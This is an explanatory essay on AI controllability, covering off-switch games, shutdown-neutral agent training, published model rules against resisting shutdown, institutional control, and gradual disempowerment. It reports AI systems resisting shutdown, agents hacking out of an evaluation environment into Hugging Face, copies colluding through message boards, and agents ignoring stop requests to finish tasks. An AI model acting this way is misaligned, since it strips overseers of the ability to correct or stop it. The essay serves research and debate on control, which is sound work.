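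Still, a machine that is quite confident in an action can have reason to defer to a human if the stakes are high enough. Suppose that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01. Acting is then worth −0.1 on average, and not acting is worth 0. Deferring is better than both as long as the human errs less than about 49.7% of the time. So even a very well-informed machine would have reason to consult a mediocre overseer, provided that it kept some doubt about the worst outcomes.

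Designers could add that doubt on purpose, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants chooses worse actions. In their simulations, the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

A further objection is that a machine has no reason to defer to people once it has learned everything it can about what they want. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites an entry on the website Arbital that calls this the "problem of fully updated deference". The robot in the game defers because it can still learn something from the person's choice. If it learned in the wrong way, it will be sure of the wrong answer by the time it has nothing left to learn from her, and it will have no reason to wait for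 her.

Soares and colleagues had already given an example of this. Programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction, leave it uncertain about how to do so, and expect to correct it by expressing their dissatisfaction. The system investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. It uses complaints only to decide which drug to give, and doesn't take them as a sign that its programmers described the goal badly.

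Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch even before it had finished learning, then learn what it still needed from those sources and decide for itself.

Russell and his co-authors answer part of the objection in a footnote, where they argue that even a machine that knows exactly what a person wants may need an off switch, because she may know something about the world that it does not. The billing agent might know exactly how much the company values satisfied customers, while only the engineer has heard that the bank is paying every refund twice. An agent that allows for such gaps in its knowledge is still unsure what the refunds are worth, so it still gains by asking her.

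This is a good reply as long as people know relevant things that the machine doesn't, but that advantage will probably shrink. It doesn't help with the system that drugs people, because that system misinterprets whatever they tell it.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants agents that accept shutdown however sure they are of themselves. He began with a theorem, published in 2024, about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the theorem's six assumptions:

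1. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
2. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better.
4. It does not mind when probability moves between prospects that it values equally.
5. It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards from them.
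6. It does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows.

Under these conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects after one. It will leave the button alone only if it has neither preference.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length, a condition he abbreviates to POST. A billing agent of this kind would rather close 60 complaints by six o'clock than 40, but would have no preference between either of these and closing 200 by midnight.

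Having no preference between two things is different from valuing them equally. Suppose the agent valued 40 complaints by six and 200 by midnight equally. Since it prefers 60 by six to 40 by six, it would also have to prefer 60 by six to 200 by midnight, which would give it a reason to get itself shut down early. Thornley avoids this by leaving runs of different lengths unranked. He proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a property he calls Neutrality+. Roughly, an agent with this property ignores how likely each length is when deciding what to do, so it would not spend effort making an early shutdown less likely.

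Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a group that includes Thornley, tried to train this behaviour. Their reward penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. In one set of tests, simple agents moved around a small grid collecting coins, and could press a button that postponed the end of the game. The researchers measured two things:

- Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each length. With two possible lengths it is 1 if the agent picks each half the time, and 0 if it always picks the same one.
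- Usefulness is the number of coins the agent is expected to collect, as a share of the most that any agent could expect to collect in a run of that length.

The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. Thorstad objects that the usefulness score ignores the coins an agent misses by not always choosing the long game. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An ordinary agent presses the button to get the long game and collects 100. A neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 50.5 on average, but it still gets a perfect usefulness score because it takes every coin available in each game it plays. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

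How much this matters depends on who decides how long a run lasts. An engineer who wants the billing agent to work until midnight can keep it running. A delivery robot that has to recharge its own battery is a harder case, because a robot that recharges only half the time is of little use to its owner. The grid is also an easy test of shutdown, because it has no overseer for the agent to deceive.

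Thorstad doubts that a remedy with such drawbacks is necessary. He points out that Thornley's 2024 theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop, and a request can change what an agent does. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down gives an agent evidence that carrying on may lead to disaster, which would prevent it from achieving many of the goals it might have. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also mind having defied a request, and this violates the theorem's sixth assumption.

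This is a fair criticism of the theorem as an argument that AI will cause a catastrophe. But the off-switch game showed that a request has little effect as evidence on a machine that is already certain of what people want. Caring about people's wishes would still help if developers can reliably train a system to care about them and understand them correctly.

### Written rules against resisting shutdown

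Some developers now publish rules that set out the disposition they want their models to have. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models forbids them to resist being shut down, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as 37 pages long and intended for models in 2027 and beyond. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it would apply only to models that Microsoft builds itself.

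Microsoft's draft code, as summarised by Rosenbacke and colleagues, says that models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand the scope of their work without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. The draft would also count any violation as a failure, to discourage models from going to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said the company would use the code to train its models after six weeks of public comment, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*.

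Anthropic and Microsoft have adopted much the same rule about shutdown, although they disagree about whether their AI could have moral status. Anthropic's constitution calls the question "deeply uncertain", while Microsoft's draft says that its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might have rights.

Microsoft's rule contains the word "never", so it requires more deference than the off-switch game produces. The robot in the game defers only while it expects to gain by deferring. A model that followed Microsoft's rule would stop even if it was certain that stopping was a mistake, which is how people would want a machine to behave when it is confident and wrong.

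But training on the rule only gives the model a tendency to comply, though possibly a very strong one. The model does not have to execute the rule as it would a line of code. By contrast, cancelling an agent's passwords shuts it out whatever the model produces.

Nobody can train a model on every situation it will meet. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar describe an extreme version of this problem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They imagine a trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or move on to other states, some of which it can keep returning to. They assume that every set of values consistent with its training is equally likely. If a set of values makes the agent shut down, swapping the value of being off with the value of one of those repeatable states gives a new set that makes it carry on, provided the agent cares enough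 about the future. With nine repeatable states there are nine such swaps, so the chance that the agent shuts down is at most one in ten.

Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because trained models learn general lessons. A model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training never mentioned albino snakes. He is surely right, and a model that has accepted a thousand varied requests to stop will probably accept the next. The worry is more serious for a system far more capable than any before it, which could avoid shutdown in ways its developers never thought to include in training.

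Soares and colleagues raise a different problem with prohibiting what a system still has a reason to do. If developers penalise deception, a system that gains by misleading people will look for ways to influence them that fall outside the developers' definition. The researchers compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. In their view, developers should build a system that never has a reason to resist, and a written rule achieves this only if training changes the model's goals as well as its behaviour in tests.

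The rules also need interpreting. If a billing agent stops at once but leaves its invoice helper running, it has arguably not resisted anything, but the engineer would hardly call it shut down. Models also do not always obey even a plain request. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which inserts requests to stop into recorded agent runs, reports that the reasons agents gave for not complying included giving priority to the task. Even a model that obeyed perfectly would need someone with the authority to give the order. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that this is a question about people, which no rule for the machine can settle.

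## The view that institutions can control AI as they control other technologies

Some researchers expect control of AI to come mainly from the organisations around a model, regardless of how its developer has trained it to behave. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out this view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They argue that AI is a tool, and that people can keep control of it with methods they already use elsewhere, such as audits, access rules and safety regulation, without a technical breakthrough or drastic new policies. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI's effects will be minor.

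### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish two steps toward losing control of AI. First, AI systems become more capable, and then capable systems gain power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep rising indefinitely, so they focus on keeping capable systems from gaining power. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that this is possible, and try to give powerful systems the right goals instead.

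The dental software company's billing agent normally cannot refund a customer until somebody gives it access to the company's bank account, however good it becomes at finding errors. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people owe their power more to knowledge and tools than to their brains. They count AI as one of those tools, so they compare machines with people who use AI, and they expect machines to far outperform such people in only a few tasks, such as chess, where fast calculation decides the game. When other work needs superhuman speed, such as running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts and keep people in charge of the whole.

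On this basis, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters for control because Hinton expects a superintelligent system to talk people out of using the off switch. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that events have refuted both predictions or soon will. The one about persuasion is hard to judge, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted experiments in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity. Giving away £20 is not necessarily against a person's interests, and it is a much smaller step than disabling a safety system.

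Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues in an essay for the Internet Governance Project that humans decide which tasks AI performs. He is answering the physicist Max Tegmark, who asked what will happen once machines outsmart people at all tasks. Mueller argues that machines have no values except those people give them. To act against its program, a machine would have to be alive, by which he means able to preserve itself and reproduce without human help. Today's machines depend on people for energy and materials, and they have an off switch. Even when a weapon selects its own targets, he holds the people who programmed and deployed it responsible for the killing.

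Mueller is right that the machines depend on people and that people remain responsible, but choosing a system's task does not determine how the system will carry it out. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recounts that hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them. OpenAI described this as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. The agents did not need to be alive in Mueller's sense to find a way of doing OpenAI's task that OpenAI did not want.

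### How a system earns permissions

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give a system important work only after it has done less important work well. They imagine a robot sent to buy paper clips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paper clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone considered letting it run a factory. A system that takes orders too literally would therefore fail before it could do much damage.

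They also expect this to happen slowly. One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the illness. Such failures make hospitals cautious. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to rearrange buildings and jobs around it. In 2026 Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that he still expects AI's effects to take decades. If he is right, lawmakers can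 watch how people use AI and adjust the rules as they go.

Narayanan and Kapoor also look for safety in the system around the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords. An email filter on the victim's side can do more because it detects suspicious patterns across many messages. In *At a glance*, they compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. For the billing agent, their approach would mean giving it only the passwords it needs, logging what it does, making its changes easy to undo and stopping it automatically at preset signs of trouble. They do not recommend that a person approve every action, because the reviewer would either start approving everything without reading it, or her company would lose business to a less careful one.

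That second danger threatens the other precautions too. If a competitor's agent can settle a complaint in a minute because it has full access to the bank account, the dental software company has a reason to give its own agent the same access. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such races are old. Steamboat owners, meatpackers and mining companies neglected safety while other people suffered the harm, and stopped when regulation made the companies bear the consequences. In self-driving cars, Waymo has been careful and leads the market. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

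Social media developed differently, as they acknowledge. Companies raced to make their feeds more compelling, and regulators were slow to respond. When a car hits someone, the harm is easy to see and the maker's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still argue about how news feeds affected their readers. AI agents will cause some harms that are easy to see, such as a wrong refund on a bank statement, and others that may never be noticed, such as slightly bad advice given to a million people.

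The events of 2026 weaken the expectation that companies will grant permissions carefully. Kapoor and Narayanan now write that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They believe known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If they are right, that supports their claim that people can control today's agents without perfecting the agents' goals, but one of the richest AI companies also could have prevented the attack and did not use the methods it had.

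### Controllers who know less than those they control

People often control others who are cleverer or better informed. A hospital's board can direct its surgeons even if none of its members could perform surgery. It can compare death rates, ask outside surgeons for their opinion, set budgets and dismiss anyone. A judge can constrain a corporation with ten thousand engineers by ordering it to hand over documents, fining it or freezing its accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that simpler, more reliable AI systems could similarly oversee more capable ones.

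Boards and courts can exercise control without outthinking the people they oversee. They can keep important powers in separate hands, hear from rivals who have a reason to expose a fault, and impose sanctions that people fear. They also usually have time to act. All of these are harder to rely on when an agent is fast and can copy itself or be copied by people.

**Separation of powers.** In a well-run company, the clerk who requests a payment cannot also approve it, so a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice. Software can separate an agent's powers just as strictly. A billing agent could draft refunds, while another program holds the only password to the bank account and rejects any refund above £200. This works until the agent can break into the other program. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's agents hacked their way out of the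 controlled environment where it was evaluating them. The barriers have to withstand the best hacker among the agents, so they need to improve as the agents do. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that the barriers can keep up, given enough investment.

**Rivals.** Colleagues may expose a surgeon who hides his mistakes, because they disapprove or want his job, and a corporation's staff can testify against it. AI agents can check one another's work, but copies of one model make poor rivals. If two checkers each miss one bad payment in ten, independently of each other, only one in a hundred gets past both. If the second checker is a copy of the first, it may miss exactly the same payments, and one in ten still gets through. Copies may also cooperate. OpenAI's agents secretly communicated through message boards before the attack, according to Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents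 Are a Normal Accident*. A checker from another developer would probably do better, though it may miss some of the same payments if it was trained on similar text.

**Sanctions.** Fines and prison work because people care about money and freedom. Nobody knows how to punish an AI agent in a way that reliably deters it, and deleting one copy does not affect the others. A court can fine the company that deployed the agent, which gives the company a reason to be careful beforehand but does not stop copies that have already spread beyond its machines. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread far faster than he intended, and within hours it had reached about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the network. By then he could not stop it, whatever punishment he faced. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security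 specialist at the University of Toronto, said in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that if an AI system spread a worm, people would have to interrupt every copy at the same time, device by device.

AI agents can act faster than institutions can respond. A corporation needs months to build a factory, so a court that takes weeks to hear a case can still stop it. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, so no board could have met in time to stop the break-in. Institutions can sometimes deal with speed by deciding in advance. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules introduced circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically when prices move too far. But such rules require knowing beforehand what to measure, and a misleading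 email to a customer is harder to measure than a falling share price.

The comparison with boards and courts therefore answers the claim that the more intelligent party always ends up in charge. But people have to control a fast agent mostly before it starts, by building the barriers, choosing independent checkers and setting the automatic limits. This costs money, and companies need a reason to spend it.

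### Whether markets and liability are enough

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks companies already have that reason. In September 2026, while arguing against calls to slow AI development, he said market incentives and legal liability were the best safeguards, according to NDTV. Customers avoid products that harm them, and a company that expects to pay for damage will try to prevent it. An advantage of liability over detailed rules is that no regulator has to foresee the fault. The company, which knows its own system best, can look for the cheapest way to make it safe.

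Suppose, for illustration, that a precaution costs $200 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. It prevents $1 billion of expected damage, so it is worth buying, and a company that would have to pay for the whole disaster will buy it. But a company worth $10 billion can pay at most $10 billion. The precaution saves it only $100 million on average, less than the precaution costs, so the company does better to take the risk. If victims could prove what caused the damage only half the time, the saving would fall to $50 million.

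Narayanan and Kapoor recognised both problems in 2025. They wrote that a careless company going out of business is little consolation if it takes civilisation down with it, and they listed uncertainty about causes among the limits of liability. They now want lawmakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, but also call for research on control, usable safety tools and standards for how the companies govern themselves. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) calls for strict antitrust enforcement and a legal duty to people other than majority shareholders. Such a duty would affect how boards use their control, since a board that answers only to shareholders may competently direct its experts towards a risk that other people bear.

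Alexandr Wang, Zuckerberg's chief AI officer, seems less confident than Zuckerberg. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (November 2026) quotes a post in which Wang wrote that a good future "likely involves the whole industry taking meaningfully different actions" from its default path. Markets and the threat of lawsuits were already part of that path.

Liability therefore helps institutions control AI harms that are limited and easy to trace, such as wrong refunds. For the largest harms, it gives companies too little reason to be careful, and compensation may be worthless.

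### Inside the laboratories

Slow adoption gives lawmakers time only if the danger comes from adoption. But a developer can use a new model for its own work before any customer has it, and the attack on Hugging Face resulted from a developer's evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor assumed in 2025 that the danger came mostly from adoption, so they did not think the speed of research mattered much. They now admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity, where agents can do harm without anyone adopting them.

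The objection becomes stronger if AI speeds up AI research. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects this to make progress much faster within a year or two, according to the introduction to his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Developers might then be using far more capable models internally while outside institutions were still writing rules for the released ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough.

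Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this argument, replying that AI development already relies heavily on AI and that automation is more likely to increase gradually than all at once. In August 2026 they reported, from two case studies, that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. That is a small sample, and an agent that fails at open-ended research may still speed up the people who do it. Their stronger argument is that a breakthrough in a laboratory does not by itself transform a hospital or a bank. This is a good reason to expect slow economic effects, but slow adoption offers little protection against an agent that attacks other companies from the laboratory's own computers.

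Their proposed standards for how AI companies govern themselves would bring institutional control inside the laboratory. This fits their general approach, but inspectors would lose the advantage of time, because they would have to keep pace with the developers instead of waiting for the product to reach the market.

### Warnings and defenders

Two of their other expectations have held up better. They expected dangerous behaviour to appear early and in a fairly mild form, and Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents of 2026 support this. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. Silicon Prairies likewise compares the attack to Morris's worm, an accident that prompted government and industry to prepare for deliberate attacks.

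Christiano is less optimistic about the same events. He thinks the attack unfolded nearly as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents were not trying to take over fully and did not treat people as obstacles to overcome. Both interpretations fit what happened. An early warning is useful if institutions respond before much more capable agents arrive, and the dispute is mostly about how much time institutions have to do so.

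Narayanan and Kapoor also warned in 2025 that restricting AI models could leave defenders without good tools while determined attackers built their own. When Hugging Face tried to defend itself in July 2026, it could not use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic and had to use Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The Trump administration had required the companies to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted, except that the attacking agents belonged to OpenAI. The limits on what customers could do with released models did not restrain agents that the developer was running internally. The episode cannot settle whether the limits were a mistake overall, because it does not show how many attacks by customers they prevented.

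### Dependence

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, thinks the debate about kill switches misleads people into seeing a machine with a will of its own as AI's greatest risk. He thinks people's growing dependence on AI is the more concrete danger, NDTV reports. Dependence can keep an institution from controlling AI even when the AI follows every order. Papernot points out in the same article that once businesses and public services rely on AI, cutting off its computing power will also stop their legitimate work, at enormous cost. A judge might readily order one company to stop using a billing agent but hesitate if such an order would close a hospital.

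Slow adoption delays this problem but does not remove it. A system that does minor work well is given more important work, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and each success makes it more reasonable to let go of the people who used to do the job. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work, which would preserve some expertise. But a supervisor who can spot a mistaken refund may not be able to process a thousand refunds by hand. To remain able to shut the system down, an organisation has to pay for spare staff and equipment, which look wasteful when they aren't needed.

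## The view that control is given away gradually rather than seized

Proponents of the fourth view expect people to lose control of AI mainly through decisions made for other reasons, even if no system ever resists its overseers. For example, an organisation that dismisses the staff an AI system has replaced usually means only to save money, but it also gives up its ability to do without the system. Most parts of the idea are older than today's AI. Historians and political theorists developed them from the 1970s onwards, while studying power stations, cars and government departments.

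### Who controls a large technical system

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, recalls in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that a speech at the University of California, Berkeley, first made him think about technology and politics. The speaker, in December 1964, urged students to throw their bodies on the gears of an odious machine until it stopped. Winner later saw a contradiction in the speech, because people may have to oppose institutions for which they also feel considerable affection. The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* identifies his book's central question as what governs an advanced technological society, rather than who does. A system's requirements govern to the extent that they constrain whoever wins an election. For example, a new energy minister may detest coal, but if half the country's power stations burn it, she will have to buy it from her first day in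 office.

People can get into this position through what Winner called technological drift. According to The Society Pages, this means that they commit themselves to technical systems gradually, without realising how hard it will be to withdraw, and that each means they adopt requires further means. The dental software company's billing agent, for example, needs records in a format it can read and staff who know how to instruct it. Winner also described reverse adaptation, in which, as Mars Hill Audio explains, people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. If the agent closes complaints quickly but is bad at calming angry dentists, the company may gradually come to think of good service as fast service. It would then be reaching all its goals, so by the definition Chin and colleagues use it would have lost no control, even though it had changed its goals to ones the agent could reach.

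Thomas Hughes, a historian at the University of Pennsylvania, studied how electric power spread. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that he treated banks, factories and power companies as parts of one system, which no inventor drove alone. As the system grows, it gains what Hughes called technological momentum. A bank has lent money for a power station, an engineer has spent twenty years learning to run it, and a town has built its factories around the supply. None of them controls the system, but each has a reason to resist changing it. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an American Heritage interview from the mid-1980s, Hughes described a large corporation that encouraged his friend, a major inventor, to leave and paid for his new workshop because it wanted to free him from the momentum of its own bureaucracy.

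In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is difficult and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission on motor cars in the 1900s, which worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. His argument is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that slow adoption will give lawmakers time to learn, because it also gives people time to build around the technology. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people could correct or abandon at a reasonable cost.

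In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He wanted to judge each official by what he or she had contributed, rather than blame only the person at the top or everyone equally. The same arrangement also limits each official's control, since a policy that forty people each shaped a little will not change just because one of them regrets it.

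### The charge of determinism

Critics say that theories like these treat machines as the cause of historical change and people as powerless to direct it. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. If that were literally true, warning people about drift would be pointless, because they could do nothing about it.

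Hughes answered that society and technological systems shape each other. Society largely shapes a young system, while an old one with a lot of momentum does more of the shaping. Even then, people can redirect it, though doing so is slow and expensive. He told American Heritage that British local governments delayed large electric power systems for years because such systems did not suit the patchwork of small authorities that the British valued. American carmakers kept making large cars while petrol was cheap, but when energy prices rose, small European cars suited Americans too.

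*Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's concept, similarly argues that the course of technology is not inevitable, but that people are not free to make whatever they please. The historian Thomas Misa found that scholars who study history on a large scale tend to give machines a causal role, and that those who study it close up do not. On a large scale, electricity seems simply to have spread across Europe, while the minutes of one town council show that councillors argued about it and voted. Any argument about what AI will do to whole economies takes the large-scale view, so it can easily leave out decisions like these.

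Believing in technological determinism can also help make it true. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who point out that there are real consequences when influential people believe technology drives history. For example, a manager who is sure that AI will soon do all purchasing has little reason to train another buyer.

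### Why economies, states and cultures have served people

The older theories do not explain why AI should be any worse than electricity, which also had great momentum and left most people better off. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer a reason in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have needed human labour, thought and cooperation to function. This second influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. Electricity did not remove it, since power companies still needed workers and customers, but AI might.

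Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to pay for labour. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but somebody has to know what to calculate. If AI can do the rest too, income will go mainly to whoever owns the AI systems, and businesses will increasingly produce what those owners and systems want. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but have few such obligations for software. Young people may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to have, which would make them easier to replace.

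Rising wages would be poor evidence that workers were keeping their influence. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for some time as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all. While a few tasks still need people, cheap machine labour makes those people more valuable.

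Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A ruler who needs educated workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and grant rights, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. It might also replace police officers, who can refuse orders to fire on a crowd, with machines that would carry out those orders.

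The evidence from oil states is mixed. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Pensioners in many democracies do little paid work, yet governments are careful not to offend them. So political rights can survive after a government's need for its people, which may have helped create those rights, has weakened. But Norway's citizens still run its economy and staff its police, and pensioners live among working people who expect to be old one day, so neither case shows what would happen if a government stopped needing almost everybody.

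Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a competition among ideas and customs for human hosts. A good recipe spreads because it helps the people who use it. A harmful ideology can spread too, but if it ruins the community that holds it, it usually declines with that community. AI systems that write, select and pass on material could keep such an idea going even as the community declines. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes produced a moody, occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

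Kulveit and colleagues admit that Sydney did little harm. The old limit was also never very strong, since several ideologies killed millions of people before they failed. This is the most speculative of the three cases, but part of it doesn't depend on dangerous ideas. Indigenous artists in North America now have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures have little influence over the states they live in. Human culture could flourish in the same way while having less and less effect on what happens.

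### When one system is used to correct another

People normally use one of these systems to correct a fault in another. If the economy stops paying people, the state can tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this would solve one problem but worsen another, because citizens would depend on the state for their income when it no longer needed their taxes. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI media would gain power over what they read. Giving voters more direct power over the government would leave it more exposed to whatever was shaping their opinions.

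Companies would also use their growing wealth to influence laws and attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. But many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned smoking in restaurants, and public attitudes to smoking changed greatly. The links between economy, state and culture therefore need not make a problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues claim that these links favour human interests only if somebody uses them for that purpose. Voters, doctors and judges turned against tobacco, and governments could not easily ignore them.

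### A company that hands over three jobs

A hypothetical chain of forty hardware shops shows how a series of sensible decisions can lead to dependence. The personnel director lets an AI agent do the hiring because it reads two thousand applications overnight and the people it picks stay longer. A year later, the marketing director hands pricing to a second agent, which adjusts thirty thousand prices every day. The operations director then gives purchasing to a third agent, which can see the planned prices and order stock to match. Suppliers start using their own agents, which agree contracts with the chain's agents at night.

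The last column of this table shows how much harm an agent would have to do each year before it was worth taking the job back, if the chain spreads the cost of taking it back over five years. This threshold is the yearly saving plus a fifth of that cost.

| Job | Yearly saving | One-off cost of going back | Yearly harm that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | £200,000 | £100,000 | £220,000 |
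| Pricing | £600,000 | £1 million | £800,000 |
| Purchasing | £1 million | £5 million | £2 million |

The chain only has to find a few recruiters to take back hiring. Taking back purchasing is much harder because the old buyers have retired and some suppliers no longer employ anyone to answer the phone. Human buyers also couldn't keep up with thirty thousand price changes a day, so the chain would have to take back pricing as well.

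Part of the increase in the last column is harmless, because it makes sense to put up with more trouble from a more useful tool. But the share due to the cost of going back also rises, from about a tenth of the figure for hiring to half of the figure for purchasing. This rise is momentum in Hughes's sense. The chain could have limited it by following Collingridge's advice. If it had kept two experienced buyers for £100,000 a year, and going back had then cost only £2 million, £1.3 million of yearly harm would have been enough to justify taking purchasing back.

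Competition makes this precaution harder to afford. Suppose every rival chain makes the same three changes and passes the savings on to customers. The chain is then no more profitable than before the changes, but if it alone reversed them, its costs would be £1.8 million a year higher than its rivals'.

Each director made a defensible decision about one department, and nobody decided that software should run the company. The owner can still stop any of the agents immediately, though some shelves would be empty within days. She can also change their targets, but each year she knows less about which targets to set, because most of what she hears about the business now comes from the agents' reports.

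### Whether AI's gain is people's loss

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) puts this worry in a general form ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's whole future):

1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore give them most decisions in which competence matters.
3. AI systems will often be able to take other decisions too, by manipulating the situation.
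4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. A future that people do not control will be bad by human standards.

The gradual view does not need the third step, but it needs something like the fourth, which is doubtful as stated. AI Impacts itself lists the main counterargument, that people do not generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are, even if it makes many decisions while carrying out their wishes. A thermostat decides when to turn the boiler on, and the family still controls the temperature. The number of decisions matters less than whether people set the goals and can tell if the system is meeting them. The family can feel whether the house is warm, but the owner of the hardware shops has a much harder time telling whether she got a good deal on screws.

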